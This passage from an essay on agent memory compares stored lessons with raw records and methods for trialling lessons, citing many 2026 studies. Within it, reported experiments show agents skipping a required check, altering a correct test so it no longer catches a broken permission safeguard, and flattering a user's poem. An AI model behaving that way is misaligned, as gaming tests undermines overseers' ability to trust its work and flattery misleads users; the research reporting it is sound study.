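An agent that stores no lesson can still keep the raw record of the episode and retrieve it later. This avoids the errors that arise when a model turns episodes into lessons. Those errors can be large even when the episodes are flawless.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles one at a time, each with its correct solution. In the standard condition it had to update a store of written lessons after every puzzle, and could reword earlier lessons as it did so. The researchers then tested it on 50 unseen puzzles of the same types. Other conditions restricted what the model could do to the store:

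| What the memory holds | Unseen puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model may reword after every puzzle | 43.2% |
| Lessons that the model may only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that the model may add or delete, but not reword | 64.0% |
| Lessons that the model adds without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The puzzles and their correct solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

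So the 400 correct solutions raised the agent's score by 38 points when left unchanged, but by fewer than five after the model had turned them into lessons and repeatedly rewritten those lessons. Much of this loss came from the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that the model merged puzzles of different types and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and that each new version started from the mistakes of the last. But even lessons that the model wrote once and never revised helped less than the solutions did. The figures for no memory, the standard condition and the solutions are averages over ten runs, while the paper gives no margin of error for the three conditions in between.

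Stronger models had the same problem. When a coding agent could manage its memory freely, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its starting score.

Waiting before drawing lessons helped. When the model updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one, it solved 59.0% of the unseen puzzles. The purchasing agent therefore has good reason to keep its records even if it hopes to write lessons eventually, since it can't later draw a lesson from fifty deals if it has deleted them.

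The comparison applies only partly to negotiation. Every stored solution was correct, so the records served as solved examples, but the record of a deal doesn't include the best possible deal. Raw records should therefore help a negotiating agent much less than they helped here. However, rewriting did damage even though the evidence was correct, and I see no reason why it would do less when the evidence is poor.

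*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared raw records with lessons in 20 invented text games, where agents had to discover hidden and often odd rules for themselves. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and saw the consequences of their actions. One method put the complete history of earlier attempts in the prompt, while others wrote reflections, reusable workflows or revised instructions.

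Keeping the raw history is a strong and very simple method, but not always the best one. With Kimi K3, it matched or beat every other method on all four measures. Its average score was 48.0 on a scale where 100 is roughly the best known result, compared with 40.4 for Reflexion's written reflections and 31.9 for an agent that kept nothing. With Claude Opus 5, the raw history scored 48.2, behind Reflexion at 48.8 and EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, at 51.3. With GPT-5 Mini, the raw history had the best average score, but Reflexion had higher peak scores.

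One EvoTest run with Opus 5 shows how a raw history can protect against an overly broad lesson. In a game about combining gems, the agent tried one fusion of second-level gems, jade with opal, and it failed. EvoTest then wrote an instruction never to fuse second- or third-level gems, which ruled out combinations the agent had never tried. The agent's score stayed at 81 to 83 out of a possible 791 for the remaining attempts. A raw history would have shown one failed combination. But this is a single case, and Li and colleagues say it doesn't establish why the raw history did better on average.

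### When correct experience doesn't help

The break-even rule assumes that a right lesson helps. If it doesn't, no degree of certainty justifies using it.

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave coding agents a short document about an earlier bug fix in the same code base. It described where the earlier bug was, what caused it, how an agent fixed it and how the agent checked the fix. They tested five Claude models on 99 bugs. For each bug they used either the document that their system retrieved or one about the fix that the benchmark lists as related:

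| Model | Bugs fixed without memory | With the retrieved document | With the document on the related fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 26 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 42 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 50 |

The three weaker models gained one to four points, and the two strongest lost two to eight. With other versions of the memory, the strongest two lost up to nine points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document gives a weaker model a starting point, while a stronger model would have found the bug anyway and is now distracted by reasoning about someone else's bug.

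Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The table shows one run per model and condition, and Sonnet 4.5 without memory varied between 23 and 26 fixed bugs over three runs. The two strongest models fixed fewer bugs in all eight runs with memory than in their runs without it, but for either model, a single lucky run without memory would produce the same pattern.

In the IBM study, by contrast, no model did worse when given all its lessons than it had without memory. Jayaram and colleagues let each model learn from its own attempts at tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and used the benchmark's official results to decide which attempts had succeeded. On new tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 79.8% to 89.3% with all its lessons. GPT-5.5 rose from 92.3% to 95.2%, a gain about the size of the noise, and GLM-5 stayed at 87.5%.

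The two studies' results probably differ because their memories contained different kinds of information. All of the IBM tasks used the same set of apps, so a lesson about an app's quirks applied repeatedly, and the model couldn't have worked it out beforehand. An old bug fix mostly shows reasoning that a strong model can already do. By the same logic, a purchasing agent would gain more from a note that one supplier never ships in August than from a general rule about opening offers, which it could have learned from books on negotiation.

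### How a raw record can mislead

An agent can treat a raw record as a rule even though the record doesn't contain one. The record describes one course of action in full detail, with no alternatives and no indication of which details mattered. If the purchasing agent retrieves the deal for the packing machine, the easiest thing to do is copy it, and the agent then opens 30% below the asking price even though it has no stored lesson to do so.

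Liang and colleagues measured this by replacing the agent's note with the original conversation. The two models then skipped the check in 10% to 60% of episodes, usually much less often than with notes but far more often than without memory. When the task was to carry out a batch of decisions that somebody had already reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check about 83% of the time, whether it had the note or the conversation.

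In another of their experiments, raw records were almost harmless for some models but not others. Agents first repaired outdated tests for correct code, then met a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. Sonnet 5 altered the correct test so that it no longer caught the fault in 82% of episodes with its own notes, 1% with the raw records and 3% with no memory. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 45% of episodes with the raw records, compared with 11% with no memory. So raw records reduce the risk of a lesson that is too broad, but by how much depends on the model that reads them.

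Agents can also imitate an earlier solution instead of doing their own work. When Chen and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the complete transcript of the related bug fix, it worked for 50 turns instead of about 70 and fixed 24 bugs, compared with 23 in the matching run without memory. It used 70% more tokens, weighted by price. They also tried adding a shorter record of the earlier edits when the agent first failed a test. The agent fixed 27.6% of bugs when they removed the record after one turn and 24.9% when they left it in view, though this difference, too, could be chance.

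An agent can also decline to use a memory it has already stored. *Learning When to Remember* tested a component that decides whether a retrieved memory should enter a coding agent's prompt. When the researchers removed its option to abstain in ambiguous cases, the rate at which it let in the wrong memory rose from 0% to 17.5%. With the same option, the purchasing agent would negotiate without an example when no earlier deal is similar enough.

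### What refusing costs

An agent that stores nothing will repeat its mistakes. Jayaram and colleagues read hundreds of agent records and found that most failures were errors like misreading paged lists or picking the wrong contact, not gaps in knowledge, and that agents repeated these errors on other tasks. In *Learn2Play Bench*, agents that kept nothing between attempts hardly improved or got worse, and with Kimi K3 their average score was a third lower than when they kept the raw history.

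By the break-even rule, if 80% of accepted lessons are right and g and h are the same as before, refusing them all lowers the chance of success by 2 percentage points per use, or one success over fifty uses. That loss is small enough to make refusing attractive when mistakes are serious. But it grows quickly when lessons are reliable and tasks recur, as in the IBM tests, where DeepSeek-V3.2 would have failed 16 more of its 168 tasks without its lessons.

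An agent that stores nothing also loses what it knows about the person it works for. A client who has to explain every week that she wants prices in euros will soon stop using it. An agent that refuses to store causal lessons can still store a stated preference like hers. But an agent can also apply a preference more broadly than the person meant. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, people told the agent about a painful event and asked for kindness rather than advice. With its notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, compared with 21% without the notes. An agent that helps someone write would be wise to store what the person asked for and when, not a rule about how to judge their work.

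Raw records have other drawbacks. The coding transcripts in *REM* were 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long, and the agents mentioned only about a quarter of the file and function names in them. Transcripts can also contain passwords or personal data. For an agent that gives advice, the record is a private conversation, so keeping it may expose far more about the person than a one-line lesson would. Zhang and colleagues favour raw records for now, but they accept that an agent will eventually have to compress them because they can't grow forever.

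A large store is also harder to search. Jayaram and colleagues found that most of the memories that accumulate are near-duplicates, so when an agent retrieves only a few, copies of the same experience can crowd out more useful ones. A purchasing agent with 200 similar deals on file might retrieve four routine ones and miss the only one in which the seller walked away.

Stored records are only useful if somebody can interpret them later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of lasting memory, notes that agents usually store episodes without the information needed to delete, audit or roll them back. For the packing machine, the record should at least include the date, the seller, and any earlier lessons or deals the agent had in view when it chose its opening. Without those lessons and deals, a later analysis could count a hundred copies of one habit as a hundred independent decisions.

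## How can a lesson be held on trial, and what would confirm it?

An agent that doesn't store a lesson can't later find out whether it was right. It can instead store the lesson as provisional and start following it routinely only if later episodes support it. This works only if the lesson includes a prediction that later events could contradict.

### How StepLearn separates using a lesson from trusting it

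*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, a system for agents that use websites or play the text game ALFWorld. During an episode, a small helper model reviews what happened whenever an action changes the page, causes an error or brings a reward, or when the agent has made no progress for two steps. The model can then write one lesson. Each lesson has a condition (when it applies), a policy (what to do) and a predicted effect that ordinary software can check, such as "the page address changes". It also includes an observation that would count against the lesson, such as an error message.

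The system then makes two copies. The agent can use one of them from the very next step, and the system deletes this copy when the episode ends. The other copy stays in the memory store on trial, where the agent can't see it. In later episodes, the trial works like this:

1. The agent chooses an action without seeing any provisional lessons.
2. The system finds the provisional lessons that fit the context and the type of action, and fixes their predictions before the agent acts.
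3. After the action, software compares each prediction with what happened. The result supports the lesson, contradicts it or leaves the test open.
4. Each episode counts at most once for each lesson, and an episode that helped to write the lesson doesn't count at all.

The system promotes a lesson once at least two episodes have supported it and at least 67% of its conclusive tests were successes. It drops a lesson after two or more contradictions if they outnumber the successes.

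Hiding the lesson during the trial prevents the purchasing agent from filling its records with low opening offers that then seem to confirm the 30% rule.

Zhao and colleagues ran StepLearn through five rounds of the same tasks. With GPT-5-mini, it solved 59.9% of the web tasks and 84.0% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, while EvoTest, the strongest competing method, solved 55.6% and 71.3%. With a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, StepLearn solved 57.8% and 88.1%, and EvoTest solved 55.6% and 83.9%.

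These results don't show how much the trial contributed, because the researchers never ran the system without it. When they stopped the agent from using new lessons within the same episode, success fell by 0.9 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and the tasks. But with GPT-5-mini, that weaker version still solved 82% of the household tasks, about ten points more than EvoTest, so most of the full system's lead there comes from something else. That could be the lessons that passed the trial, the prompt, or the running notes the agent keeps. On the web tasks, the agent also saw records of earlier successful episodes, which never went through a trial.

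Using a lesson immediately should carry over to negotiation better than the rest of the method. If a seller reacts badly to a deadline, the agent can stop mentioning deadlines in its next message without knowing whether other sellers would react the same way. If the lesson is wrong, it lasts only until the conversation ends, though any offence it caused may last longer.

### A prediction that comes true anyway

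The promotion rule is weak when a lesson's prediction would often come true anyway. Suppose a lesson is worthless, but its prediction comes true half of the time. There is a 25% chance that its first two conclusive tests both succeed and the system promotes it. If exactly one of them fails, the lesson can still pass by succeeding in the third and fourth tests, because three out of four is 75%. That adds 12.5%, so the chance of promotion within four tests is 37.5%. If the tests continue until the rule either promotes or drops the lesson, the chance is about 40%.

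More generally, if a worthless lesson's prediction comes true with probability q, the rule promotes the lesson within four tests with probability

q² + 2q³(1 − q).

The last column of the table assumes that 30 of every 100 provisional lessons are right and that a right lesson's predictions come true 80% of the time.

| How often a worthless lesson's prediction comes true | Chance that the rule promotes the worthless lesson | Share of promoted lessons that are right |
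|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 30% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 49% |
| 30% | 13% | 74% |
| 20% | 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 1% | 97% |

In the top row, 30% of the promoted lessons are right, the same share as before the trial, so the trial achieves nothing. In the second row, about half are right, which is less than the two-thirds required in the earlier break-even example. The same two successes are strong evidence in the bottom row, because the prediction would rarely come true by chance. A useful prediction therefore has to be specific enough to fail, and the agent needs some idea of how often it would come true if the lesson were wrong.

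A prediction can easily be too safe, as in one of StepLearn's own lessons. In an online shop, the agent clicked the "My Account" link to look for a customer's past orders. The resulting lesson was to click this link to reach the account page, with the prediction that the page address would change and the agent would make progress. Only an error message counted against the lesson. It passed its trial, and the agent reported using it in at least eight later episodes. The lesson may well be useful, but passing the trial is weak evidence that clicking was a good idea, because a working link nearly always changes the page address and seldom causes an error.

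The test takes place whenever the agent performs the same type of action in a matching context, even if it wasn't following the lesson. A success therefore shows that the predicted effect occurred, but not that the policy produced it. Zhao and colleagues leave whether a lesson causes better results to future work.

StepLearn's handling of delayed results makes promotion easier still. If a test is still open when an episode ends, StepLearn counts overall success in the lesson's favour. It counts failure against the lesson only if the agent got stuck in a loop, and otherwise leaves the test open. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its episodes and gets stuck in a loop in half of the others. A worthless lesson judged on these results would have 60 successes for every 20 contradictions, a precision of 75%, which is enough for promotion.

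### Testing a lesson on purpose

A system can also create the tests instead of waiting for them. *When Should Agents Remember?* proposes a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, in which every lesson has a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier. For example, if a flight-booking task asks for a round trip with given dates, the agent should select "round trip" and fill in both dates before it searches, and a check of the booking database shows whether this worked.

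The agent tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of test tasks, called probes, and compares its scores with and without the lesson. By default, the system stores the lesson only if all of the following hold:

- On eight transfer probes, which are new tasks that the lesson should help with, the average score rises by at least three percentage points.
- On sixteen falsification probes, chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad, at most 5% fail. These include tasks at the edge of the precondition and tasks that look similar but call for different behaviour.
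- On sixteen regression probes, which the agent could already solve, the average loss is at most one percentage point.

If a lesson helps on the transfer probes but fails some of the others, the system can narrow the lesson's precondition once and test it again, because broad lessons tend to do more harm.

The falsification probes caught many lessons that looked good. In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidates. Another 101 passed the transfer threshold, but the system rejected them as too risky. On average, they failed 23% of the falsification probes. Of the lessons the full system stored, 3.6% later made the agent worse on separate tasks, compared with 10.6% without the falsification probes. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, are old, and newer ones may write fewer overbroad lessons.

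The thresholds are less precise than they look. If each probe either passes or fails, one failure in sixteen is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows none. But a lesson that fails 10% of the time would get through all sixteen probes without a failure in 19% of cases. The transfer test is much easier to pass by luck. If the agent solves such tasks half the time and runs each probe once with the lesson and once without, a lesson with no effect would seem to help 40% of the time. Repeating the probes can reduce this noise, though accepting a lesson that neither helps nor harms is the least serious kind of mistake.

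### What survives when nothing can check the probes

The method accepts a probe only if its verifier gives a stable score. For the 30% rule, that would exclude every probe that depends on what a seller does. With no probes left, the lesson could never show a gain, so the system would store nothing. Even if negotiations had a verifier, the test would need 40 suitable sellers and at least 80 negotiations, half with the lesson and half without.

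Replacing the verifier with a model's opinion raised the share of stored lessons that did harm from 3.6% to 9.4%. In the same comparison, with the same underlying model, the share was 7.9% for Agentic Context Engineering, which has no such gate. A gate that relies on a model's opinion may therefore be no safer than no gate.

Part of the method still works because the agent's behaviour can often be checked even when its result can't. The purchasing department could write sixteen short descriptions of imaginary sellers, including one with three other buyers, one who has said the price is final, and one who is the company's only source of a spare part. A simple program can check whether the agent opens 30% below the asking price in these cases. If it does, the lesson is too broad, and the company has found this out without offending a real seller. The test can't show whether the opening works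 in the cases where the lesson does apply.

Regression probes can still be used in a similar form. The company can check that the agent still stays within its budget, asks for a warranty and gets the currency right when it can see the new lesson. The rule that a lesson must be tested on fresh cases matters just as much without a verifier. If the agent rewrites the precondition after seeing the sixteen sellers, it needs new sellers for the next test, because it may just have written exceptions for the old ones.

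### Is it enough to reach the same lesson twice?

A less demanding kind of trial requires only that the agent come up with the lesson more than once. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that traded in a simulated market based on real price data and received a score after each of five learning episodes. One memory system activated a trading rule as soon as the agent proposed it. Another activated a rule only after two episodes had led to proposals with the same conditions and the same strategy.

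Waiting for a second proposal reduced the damage but didn't make memory useful. On new episodes similar to those the agents had learned from, the system that needed one proposal scored 0.46 points below an agent without memory, and the system that needed two scored 0.04 below. Under changed conditions, the one-proposal system scored 0.17 below and the two-proposal system scored 0.06 above. The second proposal may have come too late to help much, because the agent had only five episodes to learn from.

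The order reversed when the researchers changed how the market worked, so that the old rules no longer applied. After two episodes in the new market, the one-proposal system had improved by 0.72 points relative to the agent without memory, while the two-proposal system had lost 0.18. Asking for repetition may make an agent slow to give up an old rule, but the evidence is weak. None of the differences in adaptation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The one-proposal system had also started 0.63 points below the agent without memory, so part of its improvement was recovery from its own bad rules.

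Recurrence is weaker evidence than confirmation because a second proposal doesn't have to follow a success. Lin and colleagues required a strategy to recur, but not to make money both times. Both proposals can also come from a belief that the model acquired in training. Suppose the purchasing agent would write the 30% rule after 90% of its deals if the rule were right, and after 80% if it were wrong. If the rule started with a 30% chance of being right, two proposals would raise that chance to only 35%. Two successful predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true if the rule were right and a 10% chance if it were wrong, would raise it from 30% to 96%.

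The agent could still wait for a second proposal before starting a trial, so that it doesn't use scarce tests on explanations it made up on the spot.

Actual test results are better evidence, but they can also be too noisy to separate good lessons from bad ones. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had an agent draft changes to its written trading instructions. A strict gate accepted a change only if it improved the score on test episodes without making too many of them worse. Compared with an open gate, it reduced harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. With either gate, the test episodes agreed with the results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. The strict gate was safer mainly because it accepted fewer changes. A negotiating agent should expect something similar, since prices depend on chance much as trading results do.

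### Checking after every result

Agents normally check a lesson after every result and promote it as soon as it looks good, instead of deciding in advance how many tests it will get. This gives a useless lesson many chances to pass by luck. A standard statistical test with a 5% error rate raises a false alarm about 19% of the time if somebody checks it after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

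If the agent proposed a lesson that fails 10% of the time on five occasions, the lesson would have a 64% chance of passing the falsification probes at least once. The mathematical guarantee in *When Should Agents Remember?* doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a set of lessons and a number of fresh probes fixed in advance. It also relies on confidence bounds, whereas the default gate compares the raw rates with the thresholds.

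An anytime-valid gate keeps its error rate however often the agent checks. One way to build it is to treat each prediction as a bet. Let q be the chance that the prediction comes true if the lesson is worthless, and a the chance if the lesson is right. The lesson starts with a score of 1. After each test, the agent multiplies the score by

a / q if the prediction came true, and (1 − a) / (1 − q) if it didn't.

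If the lesson is worthless, the average multiplier is

q · (a / q) + (1 − q) · (1 − a) / (1 − q) = a + (1 − a) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1939, then says that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An agent that promotes lessons at a score of 20 will promote a given worthless lesson at most 5% of the time, even if it checks after every deal for years.

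If a is 80%, the gate works out as follows:

| How often a worthless lesson's prediction comes true | Multiplier after a success | Multiplier after a failure | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.29 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.22 | 2 |

StepLearn's minimum of two successes is reasonable for a prediction that would come true one time in ten by chance, but far too low for one that would come true half the time by chance. A strict gate delays the confirmation of correct lessons, which need about three tests on average in the first case and roughly 17 in the second.

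The guarantee fails if worthless predictions come true more often than the agent assumed, so the agent should choose a high estimate of q when it is unsure. The 5% limit applies to each lesson separately, so if an agent puts 200 worthless lessons on trial, up to ten can be expected to pass.

A fixed error budget limits the total instead. For example, the agent can allow the nth lesson an error rate of 5% / (n(n + 1)). These rates never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever promoting a worthless lesson is at most 5%. The first lesson then needs a score of 40, and the tenth needs 2,200. With a one-in-ten prediction, the tenth lesson would pass after four successes in a row, but with a coin flip it would need 17. An agent that writes down every idea uses up its budget quickly, which is another reason to start few trials. This budget is too strict for many purposes, and an agent that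 can easily undo its mistakes could reasonably accept a few bad lessons.

### Lessons that never get a test

A lesson can also stay provisional forever. Zhao and colleagues describe no time limit for a lesson that never gets a conclusive test, which probably matters little on a benchmark that repeats the same tasks five times. But a company that buys four used machines a year and gets a clear result from half of them can test a lesson only twice a year. A lesson that needs three successes will take at least 18 months to confirm, and one that needs seven will take at least three and a half years.

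Hiding the lesson can make the wait longer. If the purchasing agent normally opens 15% below the asking price and can't see the 30% rule, it may never make the offer that would test the rule. Showing the rule would produce those offers but remove the milder ones needed for comparison. The agent can get both kinds of offer by choosing between them at random. StepLearn's software can withhold lessons at random, which would show whether seeing a lesson improves results, but the reported experiments didn't use this option.

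Each provisional lesson should therefore have an expiry date, based on how often its condition comes up and how many tests it needs. If the trial would probably last longer than the lesson is likely to stay true, there is little point in starting it. When the date passes, the agent deletes the lesson and keeps the raw records. It should record the lesson as untested, not wrong, so that somebody who later has a better test can try again.

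### Late results and removal

StepLearn settles its open tests at the end of the episode, so it can't use a result that arrives a year later. For an agent that buys or advises, this creates a bias if good results arrive sooner than bad ones. A gate that needs two successes could promote the 30% rule after two quickly signed contracts, before the agent could see the effect on the sellers' goodwill the following year.

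The agent can avoid this by giving every prediction a due date. A test stays open until its due date. If the lesson predicted an answer and none has come by then, the test counts as a failure. When a late result arrives, the agent checks the record of the deal to see which lessons it had in view, and updates each of them. With the multiplying score, the order of the results doesn't change the total, so a late failure can take a promoted lesson back below the threshold and return it to trial.

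Both systems keep monitoring lessons after promotion, and the evidence for this is stronger than for StepLearn's trial. When Zhao and colleagues stopped their system from removing or downgrading lessons that seemed unhelpful, success fell by 2.9 to 7.6 points. On the household tasks with GPT-5-mini, success dropped from 81% in the fourth round to 68% in the fifth. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 6.5% without this monitoring, even though every lesson had passed the gate.

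The second system gives each stored lesson a violation score u. After each use, it updates the score to

ρu + (1 − ρ)V,

where V is 1 if the expected effect failed to appear or the verifier's score was too low, and 0 otherwise. The system stops using the lesson when u exceeds 0.10. If ρ is 0.95, a lesson with a clean record survives two violations in a row and loses its place after the third. Since recent violations weigh more than old ones, the system can react when a lesson that used to be right goes out of date. It keeps removed lessons in an archive, and StepLearn remembers their identity so that the agent can't add them again straight away. This helps with the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues described, in which an agent derives a deleted rule again from its old records.

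Old successes can also keep an outdated lesson in place. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that drafted new trading instructions just after the market had reversed. One draft gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost an average of 2.9 on the earlier ones. Another gained 5.3 on the earlier tasks but lost 8.9 on the new one. The gate, which limited how many tasks a draft could make worse, rejected both, so the agent had no instructions for the new market. Testing on only the two most recent tasks would have selected the draft that suited the new market. Test cases therefore need dates too, and an agent should retire old ones when it has reason to think conditions have changed, though a single bad result is rarely reason enough.

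### A prediction for the purchasing lesson

"Always open 30% below the asking price" makes no prediction that could fail. "The final price will be below the asking price" is a prediction, but hardly a test, since most buyers of used machines get some discount. The agent could write this instead:

| Part of the lesson | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A company is selling a used machine, has named an asking price and has mentioned no other buyer |
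| Policy | Open 30% below the asking price |
| Prediction | Within three weeks, the two sides sign at a price at least 12% below the asking price |
| Failure | A smaller discount, a seller who walks away, or no deal after three weeks |
| Late prediction | The seller answers the company's next enquiry, which the agent checks after a year |
| Expiry | Two years after the agent wrote the lesson |

The packing machine sold for 15% below its asking price, but that sale doesn't count as a success for the lesson because the agent drew the lesson from it. Sellers who walk away count as failures, since counting only closed deals would make low offers look more effective than they are.

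The agent can use the old invoices to estimate how often the prediction would come true without the rule. Suppose the staff bought ten used machines with milder openings and got a discount of 12% or more on two of them. That suggests a q of 20%. If the agent claims that the rule raises this to 60%, each success triples the lesson's score and each failure halves it, so three successes in a row raise it to 27, past the threshold of 20. At four purchases a year, those three purchases would take nine months.

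But two out of ten is a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. With a more cautious q of 40%, each success multiplies the score by only 1.5, so the lesson needs eight successes in a row. That takes two years, so a single failure would push the trial past its expiry date. This company may buy too few machines ever to confirm the rule.

The old invoices also come from other years, when sellers may have been more or less eager to sell. The agent could toss a coin before each purchase to decide whether to open 30% or 15% below the asking price, which would separate the effect of the opening offer from the effect of the year. It would need many deals to tell which offer works better, unless the difference is very big.

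The late prediction works differently, because sellers normally answer. If nine in ten reply to a new enquiry, one silence is only weak evidence against the rule, and one reply is even weaker evidence for it. But three silences out of four would happen by chance less than once in 200 times, and the agent should then stop using the rule even if it had been getting excellent prices.

Since nobody can undo a seller's anger, the agent should run the trial only on cheap purchases from sellers the company can do without. If the rule passes, the agent can store "with companies that sell used machines and have no other buyer, opening 30% below the asking price has gone with discounts of 12% or more", along with the number of deals behind it. The trial won't have shown that 30% is the best opening or that it works on every seller.

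## When should a person decide, and what can that person know?

The company may never buy enough machines to confirm the 30% rule by trial, so the agent could ask the head of purchasing to decide instead. She can say whether the company would rather pay a little more than annoy a long-standing supplier, because that depends on what the company wants. But she can only guess whether the low opening offer brought down the price of the packing machine, because she never saw the same negotiation with a milder opening.

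People who approve lessons often mix their preferences with claims about what works. A sales manager who changes "Hi Anna" to "Dear Dr Weber" in a draft is the authority on how she wants her letters to sound. If she adds that formal letters get more replies, she is making a causal claim, and she may have no more evidence for it than the agent.

### Learning from a writer's edits

For wishes and taste, an agent can learn from what people do to its drafts. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, described an early method called CIPHER:

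1. The agent drafts a text, and the writer edits it. The number of tokens the writer inserts, deletes or replaces is the cost of the draft.
2. If the cost is above a threshold, the model compares the two versions and describes in words a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The agent stores this description together with a numerical representation of the document.
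4. For a new document, the agent finds up to five similar earlier ones, merges their preferences and follows the result.

The researchers tested this on 200 documents per task with a simulated writer, played by GPT-4, whose wishes depended on the kind of document. It wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for example, and tweets with emojis for the abstracts of scientific papers. The agent never learned which kind of document it had. The table shows the total edits over the 200 documents, using the best version of each method:

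| What the agent used | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier drafts | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, learned early and then fixed | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated after every draft | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar earlier drafts and their edits, with no stated preference | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The writer's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

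Using a single preference for all summaries was worse than learning nothing, which is a good reason to apply a lesson only to the kind of work it came from. Written preferences also did better than raw records, unlike in the puzzle experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues. But the set-up favours written preferences, because the simulated writer was following a short one, and a human writer's taste may be too complex to describe in one line.

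An agent can get fewer edits without understanding the writer. In the version of CIPHER with the fewest email edits, the inferred preference was closer to the right one than to the others in only 36% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The method also treats a lightly edited draft as confirmation of the preference behind it. A real writer may leave a draft alone because she is busy or because it is good enough, and the agent would then store a preference she may not have.

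No experiment in the paper measured people's own preferences. In a small test, the researchers told three people which preference to apply. The participants left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

Later work uses edits to train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) combines three ways to learn from an edit: imitating the edited text, preferring it to the draft, and treating the size of the edit as a penalty. It also notes that users may not be aware of all their preferences, and that the people in the training logs may differ from those who use the agent later. Collecting better evidence takes up the writer's time. According to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), asking people to write summaries from scratch so that the agent can infer their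 style would probably make the product worse to use.

Asking the writer takes less effort. CIPHER stores preferences in plain words, so the agent can show her a preference such as "bullet points for notes on reference articles" and she can correct it within seconds. She can easily check a lesson about her own wishes, provided the agent asks rarely enough that she reads the question.

### When to trust a person's intuition about causes

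In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to determine when experts' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied experts such as fireground commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person sees predict what happens, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

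Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, even after years of practice. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people feel confident when a story is coherent, even if they have had no chance to learn whether it is true.

Feedback can even train the wrong intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues with unwashed hands, and many fell ill. His record looked excellent because he was infecting them. An agent that follows the 30% rule in every deal can build a similar record.

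A person can be skilled at one part of a job and only guessing at another. The head of purchasing may be good at noticing when a seller is about to walk away, because she learns within minutes whether she was right. She gets no such feedback on whether opening 30% below the asking price works better than opening 15% below it, because she never sees what price the same seller would have given her after the other offer. So the agent should ask her how a particular seller is likely to react, and give much less weight to her opinion on the general rule.

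### What are ten verdicts from an expert worth?

A company that introduces an agent can usually spare someone to watch its first few tasks and mark them right or wrong. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) tested how best to use ten such verdicts. They used the benchmarks' correct labels instead of a person's judgments.

One option was to improve the agent's judge. In the researchers' system, SelfSuite, the model reads the public rules of its workplace and writes a small, fixed set of judges. If the judges fail an attempt, the agent tries once more. The system could use the ten labels to change which judges counted, how it combined their scores and how high it set the pass mark. It chose the best setting on six tasks and adopted it only if, on the other four, it matched the labels better without passing more failures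 or rejecting more successes.

The other option was to put the ten graded attempts into memory. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which rewrites an agent's instructions from experience, wrote its first set of lessons from them, and the agent then continued without labels.

The researchers compared the two systems in five repeats of 50 tasks, half in simulated customer service and half in simulated apps, with GPT-5.5. The agent without either system solved 76.4% of the tasks.

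| Use of the ten labels | Solved without labels | Solved with labels | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting SelfSuite's judges | 82.4% | 84.4% | 2.0 (0.2 to 3.8) |
| Seeding ACE's memory | 81.2% | 84.0% | 2.8 (−4.6 to 10.2) |

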